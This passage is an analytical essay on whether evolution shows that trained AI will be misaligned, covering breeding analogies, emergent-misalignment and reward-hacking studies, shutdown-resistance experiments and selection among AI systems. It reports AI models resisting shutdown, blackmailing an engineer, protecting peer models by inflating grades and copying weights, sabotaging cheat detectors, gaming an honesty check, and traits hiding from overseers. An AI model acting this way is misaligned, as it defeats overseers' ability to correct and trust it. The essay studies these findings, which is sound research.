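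They add a thought experiment about a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with different molecular machinery and makes the child immune to every disease. They expect most parents would eventually want it, which would show that people love their children and not their DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection favours heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. If it favoured DNA itself, animals would have evolved to fill their cells with spare copies of their genomes, which would take little energy. If the new machinery still passed on the parents' traits, wanting the treatment would hardly count against our alignment with evolution. This is a good reply to the thought experiment, but not to the point about sperm banks, because a donor's children inherit his traits in the ordinary way.

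So both sides are right about the facts. People have spread their genes very widely without wanting to spread them as widely as possible. The sides disagree about which fact is the better guide to AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect what people want and what selection favours to diverge as technology improves, because people have welcomed each invention that gave them more of what they like, including those that led to fewer children. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, but selection hasn't stopped. Suppose 5% of couples want large families and have four children each, the rest have 1.4, and all children grow up to have families the same size as their parents'. The first group would be a majority after three generations. Real children resemble their parents much less in family size, so any recovery would be slower, but people can't move away from what selection favours indefinitely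 without selection acting against the change. Developers can also correct a system that misbehaves by retraining it, as long as they notice the problem and the system can't stop them.

Cannell agrees that a lot depends on this. If a single AI system took over the world, he says, it would be like one medieval person gaining powerful magic. He puts the chance that such a world would be good for human genes at somewhere between 50% and 90%, which he admits leaves a high risk of disaster. He expects many AI systems to share power instead, so that their differences from us average out. If 100 systems each depart from our values in independent, random directions, their average will depart only a tenth as far as a typical one does. But errors that all the systems share don't average out, and many systems are copies of the same model or come from companies that train on similar data in similar ways.

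Yudkowsky and Soares are not comforted by the idea that AI systems might care about us a little, as most people care a little about having descendants. They think a system that cared about friendliness the way we care about fitness would eventually invent something that is to friendliness what contraception is to reproduction. The system might satisfy its own version of kindness in a way no person would recognise as kind.

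Human reluctance to kill is a more encouraging example. People who killed at random probably left fewer descendants, because their neighbours killed them or drove them out. Most people now find it very hard to kill anyone, even with weapons their ancestors never saw. The reluctance varies from person to person, gives way under enough pressure, and seems weaker when someone can kill from a distance. But it is a fairly good result for a rough process with no foresight. Anyone drawing lessons for AI from human motives should count cases like this one as well as contraception.

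### What a genome can't hold

The third premise is that AI training resembles evolution. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* defends it by saying that the differences between the two processes do not affect the lesson drawn from comparing them. Critics think that one difference affects that lesson a great deal.

Natural selection shapes a brain only through genes, which influence how it grows and what it finds rewarding. To make people care about fitness itself, the genome would have had to specify the idea of fitness, because our ancestors didn't know that genes existed and couldn't learn the idea from anything they saw or felt. Pope adds that if nobody on the savannah had the concept of genetic fitness, nobody could have been born with a slightly stronger desire for it, so selection couldn't favour that desire. On this account, selection couldn't have made people aim at fitness,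 so its failure to do so doesn't show that other processes will fail.

Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, and a language model is trained on millions of descriptions of honesty and kindness before developers train it to behave well. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this makes such concepts more likely to shape the model's motives, though he accepts that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares evolution to a developer who chooses only a network's design and training settings and then hopes that it learns a particular abstract goal, an approach nobody uses to make AI safe.

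Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference but argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that it makes things worse. Our ancestors did better if they seemed honest and friendly. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the simplest way to make someone seem like a good friend was often to make them one. Gradient descent has much more room to work with. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times the size of the genome. A network that size could learn to seem friendly in countless particular situations without being friendly, much as, in their example, a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk.

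The extra room makes such a patchwork possible, but it also makes it possible to correctly learn a complicated goal that a genome couldn't specify. Both sides are therefore making claims about what gradient descent tends to find. The example of evolution can't show which side is right, because they are arguing about a difference between evolution and gradient descent.

### Old minds or new ones?

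Pope has another objection to the third premise. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope says that today's people are new systems, trained from birth in a new environment. The argument treats them as if they had been trained on the savannah and then moved to the modern world. If they behave differently from their ancestors, that doesn't show how a single trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

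A child comes to love ice cream because she eats some, her brain responds to the sugar and fat, and she becomes more likely to want it again. Natural selection couldn't discourage this on the savannah because there was no ice cream there. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* contrasts evolution with AI developers, who can withhold the reward or penalise behaviour they don't want.

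This argument is right about where a taste for ice cream comes from, but it works less well for contraception. The pill went on sale in 1960, and women who had grown up without it soon began using it because it gave them something they already wanted. An AI system could likewise take up a new opportunity without further training. Developers also have to recognise when they are rewarding something they don't want, and if the scorer is itself a neural network, they may not know everything it rewards.

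### Breeding dogs

AI developers choose their training data and decide what to reward, so some critics think they are more like dog breeders than like natural selection. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* makes this case in reply to the 2025 book. People have mostly succeeded in breeding dogs to get on with people. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. The breeds that do are mostly ones people bred for aggression.

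Selective breeding can also change behavior quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes, choosing only the tamest in each generation. According to his colleague Lyudmila Trut, 18% of the pups in the tenth generation whimpered for human attention and licked the researchers like dogs, and 35% did so by the twentieth.

But neither dogs nor foxes can outwit their breeders. The same essay admits that superintelligent dogs might replace us with ideal owners who never got tired of playing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that if careful people kept breeding a species for both intelligence and friendliness, and checked it as they went, things would probably not go wrong until the species was far more intelligent than humans. That seems plausible if the breeders can tell real friendliness from pretence. Unlike a fox, an intelligent animal that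 understood the breeding programme would have a very good reason to pretend to be tame.

### The argument without evolution

Many people who use the evolutionary argument say that they don't need it. A training algorithm checks what a system does in training, so a low error doesn't show how the system achieves it. Systems that behave identically on all the training examples can behave very differently elsewhere. In another part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves make this point without mentioning evolution. In their example, an AI system that has learned to paint a barn red may care about red barns, or about bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks.

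Suppose every door in the training maze is also red, tall and lit from above, and nothing else in the maze has any of these features. The program could learn to head for doors, red things, tall red things, or things with any other combination of the four features. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 such rules. All of them score perfectly in training, but the developers want only one. If they add doors that aren't red, every rule that requires redness fails, and seven are left. Adding short doors as well leaves three, and adding unlit doors leaves one.

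Varied training can therefore rule out only the wrong goals that depend on features the developers thought to vary. Some situations are hard to include in training. For example, no developer can safely let a system actually take control of a company to see whether it gives the company back.

Learning algorithms tend to learn some rules rather than others, usually simpler ones, so we can't assume that the right one of 15 possible rules has a probability of 1/15. "Head for doors" may be much easier to learn than the alternatives, or much harder. The argument without evolution is sound, but it only establishes the weak form. To get a probability, we have to know which rules real training methods tend to produce.

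Evolution is then a memorable illustration of the general point, but it adds little evidence once we understand that point. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares continuing to rely on evolution with estimating the casualties in the war in Ukraine from the average of past wars, when even poor reports from the war itself would be better.

### Experiments on trained systems

The problem in the red-door example has occurred in early experiments. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small percentage of the training levels made this mistake much less common.

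In the same year Rohin Shah and colleagues described a program that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong route, the program followed that partner even though it lost points.

These programs had very simple aims, if they had aims at all. Language models raise the harder question of whether learning one bad habit changes how a model behaves in general. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure software without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to software. This didn't happen when the user in the examples asked for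 insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

Developers can accidentally train a model to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might make a program's tests report success without fixing the fault. In August 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, such as filling an essay with words that an automatic grader rewarded. One of the models, GPT-4.1, went on to cheat on other tasks, wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, and tried to avoid being shut down.

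The most realistic study of this kind came from Anthropic in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models and knew were open to cheating. At about the time the model learned to cheat, its behaviour got worse on every broader test of misconduct. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of attempts, although nothing in its training had rewarded sabotage. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

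Cheating by itself isn't inner misalignment, because a model that cheats may be doing exactly what its objective rewards. In that case, the fault lies in the objective. The sabotage is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because it grew out of rewarded cheating without being rewarded itself. However, the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating worked, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how ordinary models behave.

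The researchers reduced the model's broader misconduct by 75–90% simply by telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although it then cheated in more than 99% of attempts. As with the insecure code, much depended on what the behaviour implied. A model that cheats seems to learn that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules, unless it had permission to cheat.

Other researchers have found the damage fairly easy to reverse or prevent. In June 2025 a team at OpenAI reported that training a misbehaving model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and varied the documents about AI in their training data. Adding documents in which AI systems behaved well reduced the rate of misaligned answers on the team's test from 45% to 9%, though later training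 narrowed the difference.

The remedies work on misbehaviour that researchers can detect. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system with strange motives could also be helpful in ordinary conditions, so we should look at how it behaves in unusual ones. They cite blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test that Anthropic described in May 2025. The model read invented emails saying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him in 84% of runs. The test left it few other ways to avoid replacement. In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

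These results establish the weak form of the argument without any help from evolution, but they don't establish the strong form. Trained systems sometimes generalise badly, but how badly depends on details that developers can change, such as a sentence of instructions or a few more varied examples. The experiments also suggest that language models generalise partly through human ideas about character, which the story about contraception gives no reason to expect. Training a model in one dishonest habit can therefore make it behave worse in general, and changing the meaning of the habit can prevent this. The experiments don't yet show whether the remedies will work on systems that are much more capable than their developers and can detect when someone is testing them.

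### How people acquire values

Pope, Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes think biology offers a more useful lesson in how each person acquires values during life. In this comparison, the brain's inborn rewards correspond to the reward in AI training, and a person's experiences correspond to the training data. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes contrasts his view of evolution as the designer of a learning algorithm with that of psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who give learning within a lifetime a smaller role.

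In 2022 Pope roughly estimated that 60% of our evidence about how training shapes values should come from human learning, and only 4% from evolution. The rest would come from sources such as economics and experiments on AI, and he later gave the experiments much more weight. He preferred human learning to evolution partly because humans evolved only once, whereas billions of people have grown up, each with slightly different rewards and experiences. We can also study children directly, which we can't do with our ancestors on the savannah.

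People's values usually depend heavily on what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them, however powerful she becomes. But people don't simply come to want reward. Pope imagines a button that would give someone the greatest possible pleasure but kill a member of her family. Most people wouldn't press it. They came to care about their families through rewarding feelings, but they now care about their families more than those feelings. Turner's explanation is that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so we come to value things we were thinking about when the reward came. A person who never thinks about genetic fitness can't come to value it this way.

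If AI worked like this, a system that learned to care about people wouldn't necessarily give that up for a higher score. But it might equally keep a bad value it learned early.

To use this lesson, developers would have to know which inborn rewards lead people to become kind, and how. Byrnes, who is trying to work this out, thinks the relevant circuits are mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He guesses that a reasonable description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of simplified code. Developers would also need an AI system that learns as brains do, and would have to give it suitable experiences. Getting the rewards slightly wrong could matter a lot. Perhaps one person in a hundred is a psychopath, and many of them grew up in ordinary families. A snake as intelligent as a person would probably not come to share human children's values either, even if it went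 to the same school.

It is also unclear what would count as success in human learning. If human values are whatever people learn to value, then people can't fail to learn them, and we can't infer anything from their success. We could instead ask whether parents pass on their own values, which they sometimes do and sometimes fail to do.

Developers may not want to copy human rewards exactly. As *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* points out, people can enjoy bullying, and cheating often feels good when it works. A developer could leave those rewards out of an AI, while parents can't remove them from a child.

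### Copying evolution's solutions

Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who helped propose the mutation theory of intelligence, suggests that engineers should copy the arrangements that keep animals behaving in ways that help pass on their genes. He would extend biomimetic design, the common engineering practice of borrowing designs from nature, to AI safety. Genes are simple and slow compared with the brains they build, as we may be compared with future AI. Yet most animals still look for food, avoid predators and care for their young.

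Miller illustrates how this could have happened with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Their simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each had one neural network that chose its actions and another, fixed for life by its genes, that rated how well it was doing. The creature learned to act in ways that raised its ratings. Creatures whose ratings rose when they approached predators therefore learned to walk into them. Over many generations, selection left creatures that gave high ratings to what helped them survive and reproduce.

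Miller's main lesson is that animals have separate drives for food, safety, mates and offspring, each triggered by particular signs, rather than a single master goal. A brain that tried to calculate its fitness directly would learn too slowly, because it might have to wait years to find out whether it had chosen a good mate. Other animals could also fool it easily. Miller would therefore divide AI safety into narrower problems. Designers might draw on how relatives share childcare when building household robots that look after children, and on how apes share food when building systems that share electricity with people.

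Byrnes replies that an animal can only do one thing at a time, so its drives still have to be combined somewhere. Someone choosing between watching television and going to the gym must weigh hunger, tiredness and company against one another. So engineers who gave an AI system 20 separate drives would also have to decide how it should settle conflicts between them. Twenty drives form 190 pairs that could conflict (20 × 19/2), and testing each drive by itself wouldn't show what happens when they do.

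It would also matter which animals the engineers copied. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that male lions routinely kill other males' cubs. This helps a lion spread his genes, so it is a success by Miller's standard. Evolution produced both this behavior and human friendship, and engineers would need to know what made the difference before they could copy one without the other.

Finally, Miller himself stresses that evolution reached its solutions through an enormous number of failures, most of which ended in death. Byrnes doesn't think we can infer from this how hard the problem is, because evolution solves easy problems by trial and error too. But engineers who wanted to copy evolution's method as well as its results would need a place where failures did no harm. They could use simulations, as Ackley and Littman did, provided that the systems behaved the same way outside them.

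## Will selection act on AI systems themselves?

Engineers who followed Miller's advice would have to build animal-like drives into their machines on purpose. Many people find it reassuring that machines don't already have these drives. Selection favored fear, dominance and self-preservation in animals because these helped them reproduce, so a machine that didn't evolve should lack them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal and doesn't supply the goal itself. He thinks people associate intelligence with a desire for power because human intelligence came from a competitive process that also produced that desire. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in 2019. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) quotes LeCun's view that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", so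 their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want to survive. A chess program can beat any human player, yet it does nothing to prevent its opponent from shutting it down. But their argument rules out only intelligence itself as a source of such drives. Language models learn from text written by people, who did evolve, and that text is full of characters who fear death and scheme against rivals. A model could learn this behaviour from the text. It could also work out that staying switched on is useful.

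### Staying on as a means to an end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it can't pursue the goal once someone has switched it off. He concluded that AI systems would have a strong drive toward self-preservation unless their designers built them otherwise. Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012, proposing that several instrumental goals, including self-preservation and gaining resources, would make success more likely for many different final goals in many different situations.

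Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that knowing self-preservation is useful to a system isn't enough to tell us what the system will do. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to a system, and it has a 90% chance of finishing if it blocks a shutdown and no chance if it complies. If only the task counts, blocking the shutdown gains it an expected 9 points. If disobeying a shutdown instruction also counts as a loss of 20 points, it will comply. Blocking the shutdown helps with the task equally in both cases, but in the second the penalty for disobeying is larger than the gain.

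Thorstad adds that predicting a catastrophe from the argument requires the stronger premise that a system would resist shutdown even when its actions were about to cause the catastrophe. The catastrophe would defeat many goals the system might have, such as human welfare. The argument does leave this premise out, but that doesn't make the premise unlikely, because inner misalignment could leave a system with little concern for us. We need experiments to find out how much weight real systems give to obedience.

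### Shutdown experiments

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave 13 models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a message that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

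Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over any other.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), their team describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard for compliance was stricter, and the model met it only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down.

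| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. When the model failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the maths or save its progress. It also often raised the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. The team then moved the shutdown to after the maths, so that nothing was left to finish, and the model always complied. But 1,000 runs without resistance can't prove that the model never resists, since a true rate of 0.3% would produce such a result about one time in 20.

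In the comments on the team's report, one critic replied that this was exactly what Omohundro's argument predicts. The model inferred that shutdown would interfere with its task and acted accordingly. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a cleverer system might find. One of the researchers answered that the source of the goal matters a great deal. The user can add a rule that overrides a goal set by the user's instructions, but such a rule may not override a lasting goal that the model acquired in training.

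Other experiments try to remove the task. In another of Anthropic's blackmail tests, most models still blackmailed a company executive when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would share their aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of faulty reasoning, distrust of the scenario and perhaps some desire for self-preservation. But Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that a Google DeepMind team later traced most such results to wording that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such wording, which business users hardly ever include, scheming for self-preservation fell almost to zero. *SchemeArena* (2026) also points to goals as the main cause. Giving four models an explicit long-term goal raised their scheming rates to between 74% and 81%.

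In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues gave models jobs, such as grading another model's work, where doing the job honestly would get the other model shut down. Nobody told them to protect the other model, but all the models tested sometimes did, by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights to another server. Knowing about another model also made them more protective of themselves. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of runs when alone and in 31% when it had a peer. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a rise from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o.

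*Peer preservation in LLMs*, which replicated the main results, found no significant difference between models protecting an AI system from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired. This fits better with a habit of loyalty learned from human writing, or with safety training that taught the models to avoid harming anyone, than with solidarity among machines.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning the evidence points towards the behaviour but has serious flaws. In particular, none of the studies shows convincingly that its results would hold outside an artificial setting. The rating seems right, because the experiments give good evidence that a model may resist shutdown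 when being shut down would interfere with a task, but much weaker evidence that any model values its own survival.

### Selection without a survival instinct

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems could come to act selfishly even if nobody gives them a survival instinct and they never reason their way to one. The argument in Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, runs roughly as follows:

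1. Companies and armed forces compete, so they adopt the AI agents that serve them best.
2. The same pressure leads them to give agents more decisions and to check their work less.
3. Agents with weaker scruples get more done, and agents that are hard to switch off stay in use longer.
4. Developers copy the successful agents and build new ones from them.
5. So the most influential agents will tend to be selfish.

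Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent will behave like the first most of the time, but it has more options when breaking the law would be advantageous. Or suppose one agent is easy to deactivate while another has become part of a company's daily operations. The second will probably last longer, even if it has never considered its own survival.

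Hendrycks supports the second premise with the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Neural networks replaced such programs because they worked better, although nobody can read most of what they have learned. Hendrycks also considers cooperation. Animals mostly help relatives or others who may return the favour, and he doubts that either reason would lead AI systems to help people once the systems can do everything better than we can.

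He defines selfishness very broadly, as any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. He says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts helping people to build more intelligent AI that is harder to understand. A combine harvester, which replaces farm workers, would also be selfish by this standard. Selection for such behaviour could still do a lot of damage, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will deceive their owners or resist being shut down.

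### Do AI models meet the conditions?

Natural selection requires individuals that vary, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates.

AI models certainly vary. Companies offer models with different abilities and manners, and customers often train them further for their own purposes.

AI systems also pass on traits. Developers often start a new model from an old one's weights, and even when they start from scratch they reuse code, data and methods. They also train new models on the output of old ones. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained a second model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. This worked only when the two models had started out the same or nearly the same. A trait can therefore pass to a successor without the developers seeing it in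 the data.

Finally, some models spread more than others, and users' preferences affect which ones last. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained that they missed the old model's warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Its manner kept it in service for about six more months, until February 2026, without any sign that the model was trying to survive. Selection had worked the other way in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users too much.

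The conditions for selection hold, but selection may still be weak. A model could run in many copies and answer a billion questions a day, yet contribute nothing to its successor if the company changed its methods. There are also few competitors. If only ten families of models compete, luck with staff, chips or timing could easily outweigh a trait that makes one of them spread a few per cent faster. Companies take months to train a leading model, which is too slow to produce the millions of AI generations that Hendrycks imagines within a human lifetime.

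### Domesticated machines

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions, but deny that this tells us what traits to expect. Their article, also called *The Selfish Machine*, uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development differs from the typical biological case in several ways. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so useful variation must come from something other than copying errors. Companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. Engineers can also make large changes on purpose, whereas species have to change in small steps.

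Boudry and Friederich think it matters most who does the selecting. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that standard AI models are domesticated, because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and breed at different rates, but breeders have mostly removed the aggressive ones. In an appendix, Hendrycks says that the difference between natural and artificial selection matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting whether selection will produce selfishness.

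They argue that competition between companies needn't change this, because what spreads depends on what customers and regulators reward. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Nuclear power has also become safer under heavy regulation.

The comparison with airlines is less reassuring when AI systems harm people other than their owners. A passenger on an unsafe plane is in danger, so she has a strong reason to choose a safer airline, but a company whose AI agent misleads other people's customers may profit from it. Boudry and Friederich grant that domesticated AI systems could be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, as people have bred dogs to fight. Their argument gives us some reason to expect AI systems to serve their owners, but much less reason to expect them to treat everyone else well.

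Boudry and Friederich also consider two objections. The first is that developers can't see how their models work. But for most of history, breeders didn't know how heredity worked, and they still produced friendly dogs, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes too. The second is that a clever system could hide its selfishness until selection was over. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks needs to prove. However, a system could also escape selection without planning to.

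### How much removal is enough?

Suppose 10% of the AI systems in use have a harmful trait that makes them spread 1.2 times as fast as the rest. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it starts at 1 to 9, and each round of copying and replacement multiplies it by 1.2. Since 1.2¹² is about 8.9, the trait reaches half the population in about 12 rounds.

Now suppose overseers remove a fraction r of the systems with the trait in each round. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.2 × (1 − r), so the trait declines if

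r > 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%.

If people remove only 10%, the trait still reaches half the population, but takes about 29 rounds. If they remove 30%, its share falls to 1.4% after 12 rounds. So they don't have to catch every bad system to reverse the direction of selection, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view.

However, the trait may keep reappearing. If 1% of the systems without it acquire it in each round of training, then removing 30% of the systems with it never eliminates the trait, and its share settles at about 6%. If overseers mistakenly remove 5% of the harmless systems too, they have to remove about 21% of the harmful ones to make the trait decline. The overseers may also be the companies that profit from the faster spread, which would give them a reason to look less carefully.

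The most important omission is the possibility that some systems escape detection. Suppose one in a hundred of the systems with the trait has a form of it that the overseers can't detect, and the overseers remove 30% of the other systems with the trait each round. After 12 rounds they will find the trait in only 1.3% of systems and may think they have nearly eliminated it. But another 1% have the hidden form, which will reach half the population after about 37 rounds.

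This has happened to rice farmers, who pull up the weeds they recognise. Over the centuries, some barnyard grass has come to look like young rice, without any intent to deceive. In 2019 Chu-Yu Ye and colleagues traced this change in Chinese barnyard grass back about 1,000 years. Boudry and Friederich could reply that farmers don't control how weeds reproduce, whereas developers do control which models they copy. But developers still have to choose based on what they can observe.

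Something similar has happened in software. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code and keeps promising versions to build on. Its score on a test of fixing real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. In another experiment, the researchers selected for versions that didn't falsely claim to have used their tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers' check relied on. The researchers noticed because they could read the code it had changed, which is much harder to do with a model's weights. The language model stayed the same throughout, so only the software around it evolved.

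### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems go feral like domesticated animals that escape and choose their own mates. This would happen if the systems copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied and competed for computing power and money, selection would favour those best at surviving and taking resources, and people would no longer choose which systems were copied. This could happen by accident or because someone deliberately set up such a contest.

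Nobody has shown that current systems could sustain this. Uuk and colleagues call the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed conflict. In the peer experiments, Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights to a new server in up to 97% of trials, but the researchers had given it access to the files and a place to copy them. An escaped copy of a large model would also need many specialised chips, and would have to keep paying for them or use them without the owner noticing.

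Boudry and Friederich suspect that even feral systems wouldn't evolve blindly for long, because a system much more intelligent than we are would presumably plan its own improvements instead of leaving them to trial and error. Boudry says he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously than before, while Friederich worries about them less but still fears other kinds of AI disaster.

Domestication may also fail gradually, without any AI system escaping. Boudry notes that cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding, because breeders started with wild animals and changed them only superficially. He wants AI systems to have no trace of this survival instinct. But language models are trained on human writing, so developers may also be taming something that started out with the habits of evolved creatures.

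### People and AI changing each other

The AI systems people select can also change what people want. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported in 2024 that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", had become more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. If developers then train models on transcripts of those talks, the models will learn partly from speech that earlier models influenced. This hardly matters for vocabulary, but it would matter more if people who spent years with flattering assistants came to prefer flattery, because they would then select AI systems by different standards.

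The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that people and AI might eventually become a single evolutionary individual. Something like this happened when bacteria living inside other cells became mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy. Neither partner can now reproduce without the other. For selection to act on human–AI pairs, the pairs would have to differ and pass their joint traits to the next generation. A child might inherit an assistant that had adapted to her parents, for example, but most people change their software far more often than once a generation. The idea is speculation about the distant future, and such a partnership might not be good for the human partner.

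### What competition could remove

Nick Bostrom raised a more general worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He doubted that continued competition would preserve what we value, even if every competitor was intelligent and planned ahead. The same doubt applies to Boudry and Friederich's hope that intelligent systems would take charge of their own evolution. Even if every system planned very well, those that planned for their own expansion would come to outnumber those with other goals.

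Suppose two kinds of agent both earn 10% a year on what they own. One kind reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its income on music, friendship and other things it enjoys for their own sake, so its wealth grows by only 9% a year. If the first kind starts with 1% of all wealth, it will own half after about 500 years, even if no agent ever attacks another.

Bostrom noted that humour, art and play may have evolved partly as displays that are hard to fake, like the peacock's tail. If future minds could inspect one another's abilities directly, they would no longer need such displays, and competition might remove them. He also imagined minds that hand over one mental task after another to more efficient specialised programs until nobody is conscious any more. An economy like that could be extremely productive without containing anyone who benefits from it. This could happen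 only if none of the work requires consciousness, and nobody knows whether any of it does.

Competition might also preserve some of what we value. Friendship can help agents cooperate, and time that looks wasted may lead to discoveries. In the example, the second kind of agent would keep up if its pleasures raised its return from 10% to just over 11%.

If they don't, a modest tax could still protect it. Taking a tenth of the first kind's income would make both grow at 9%. But the tax would have to reach everyone, since any group that escaped it would gradually take over. Bostrom therefore concluded that only a "singleton", a single authority able to make and enforce decisions for the whole world, could control evolution in the long run. He allowed that this might be a democratic world government, but it could also be a dictatorship or a single AI system, and no competitor would be left to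 correct its mistakes.
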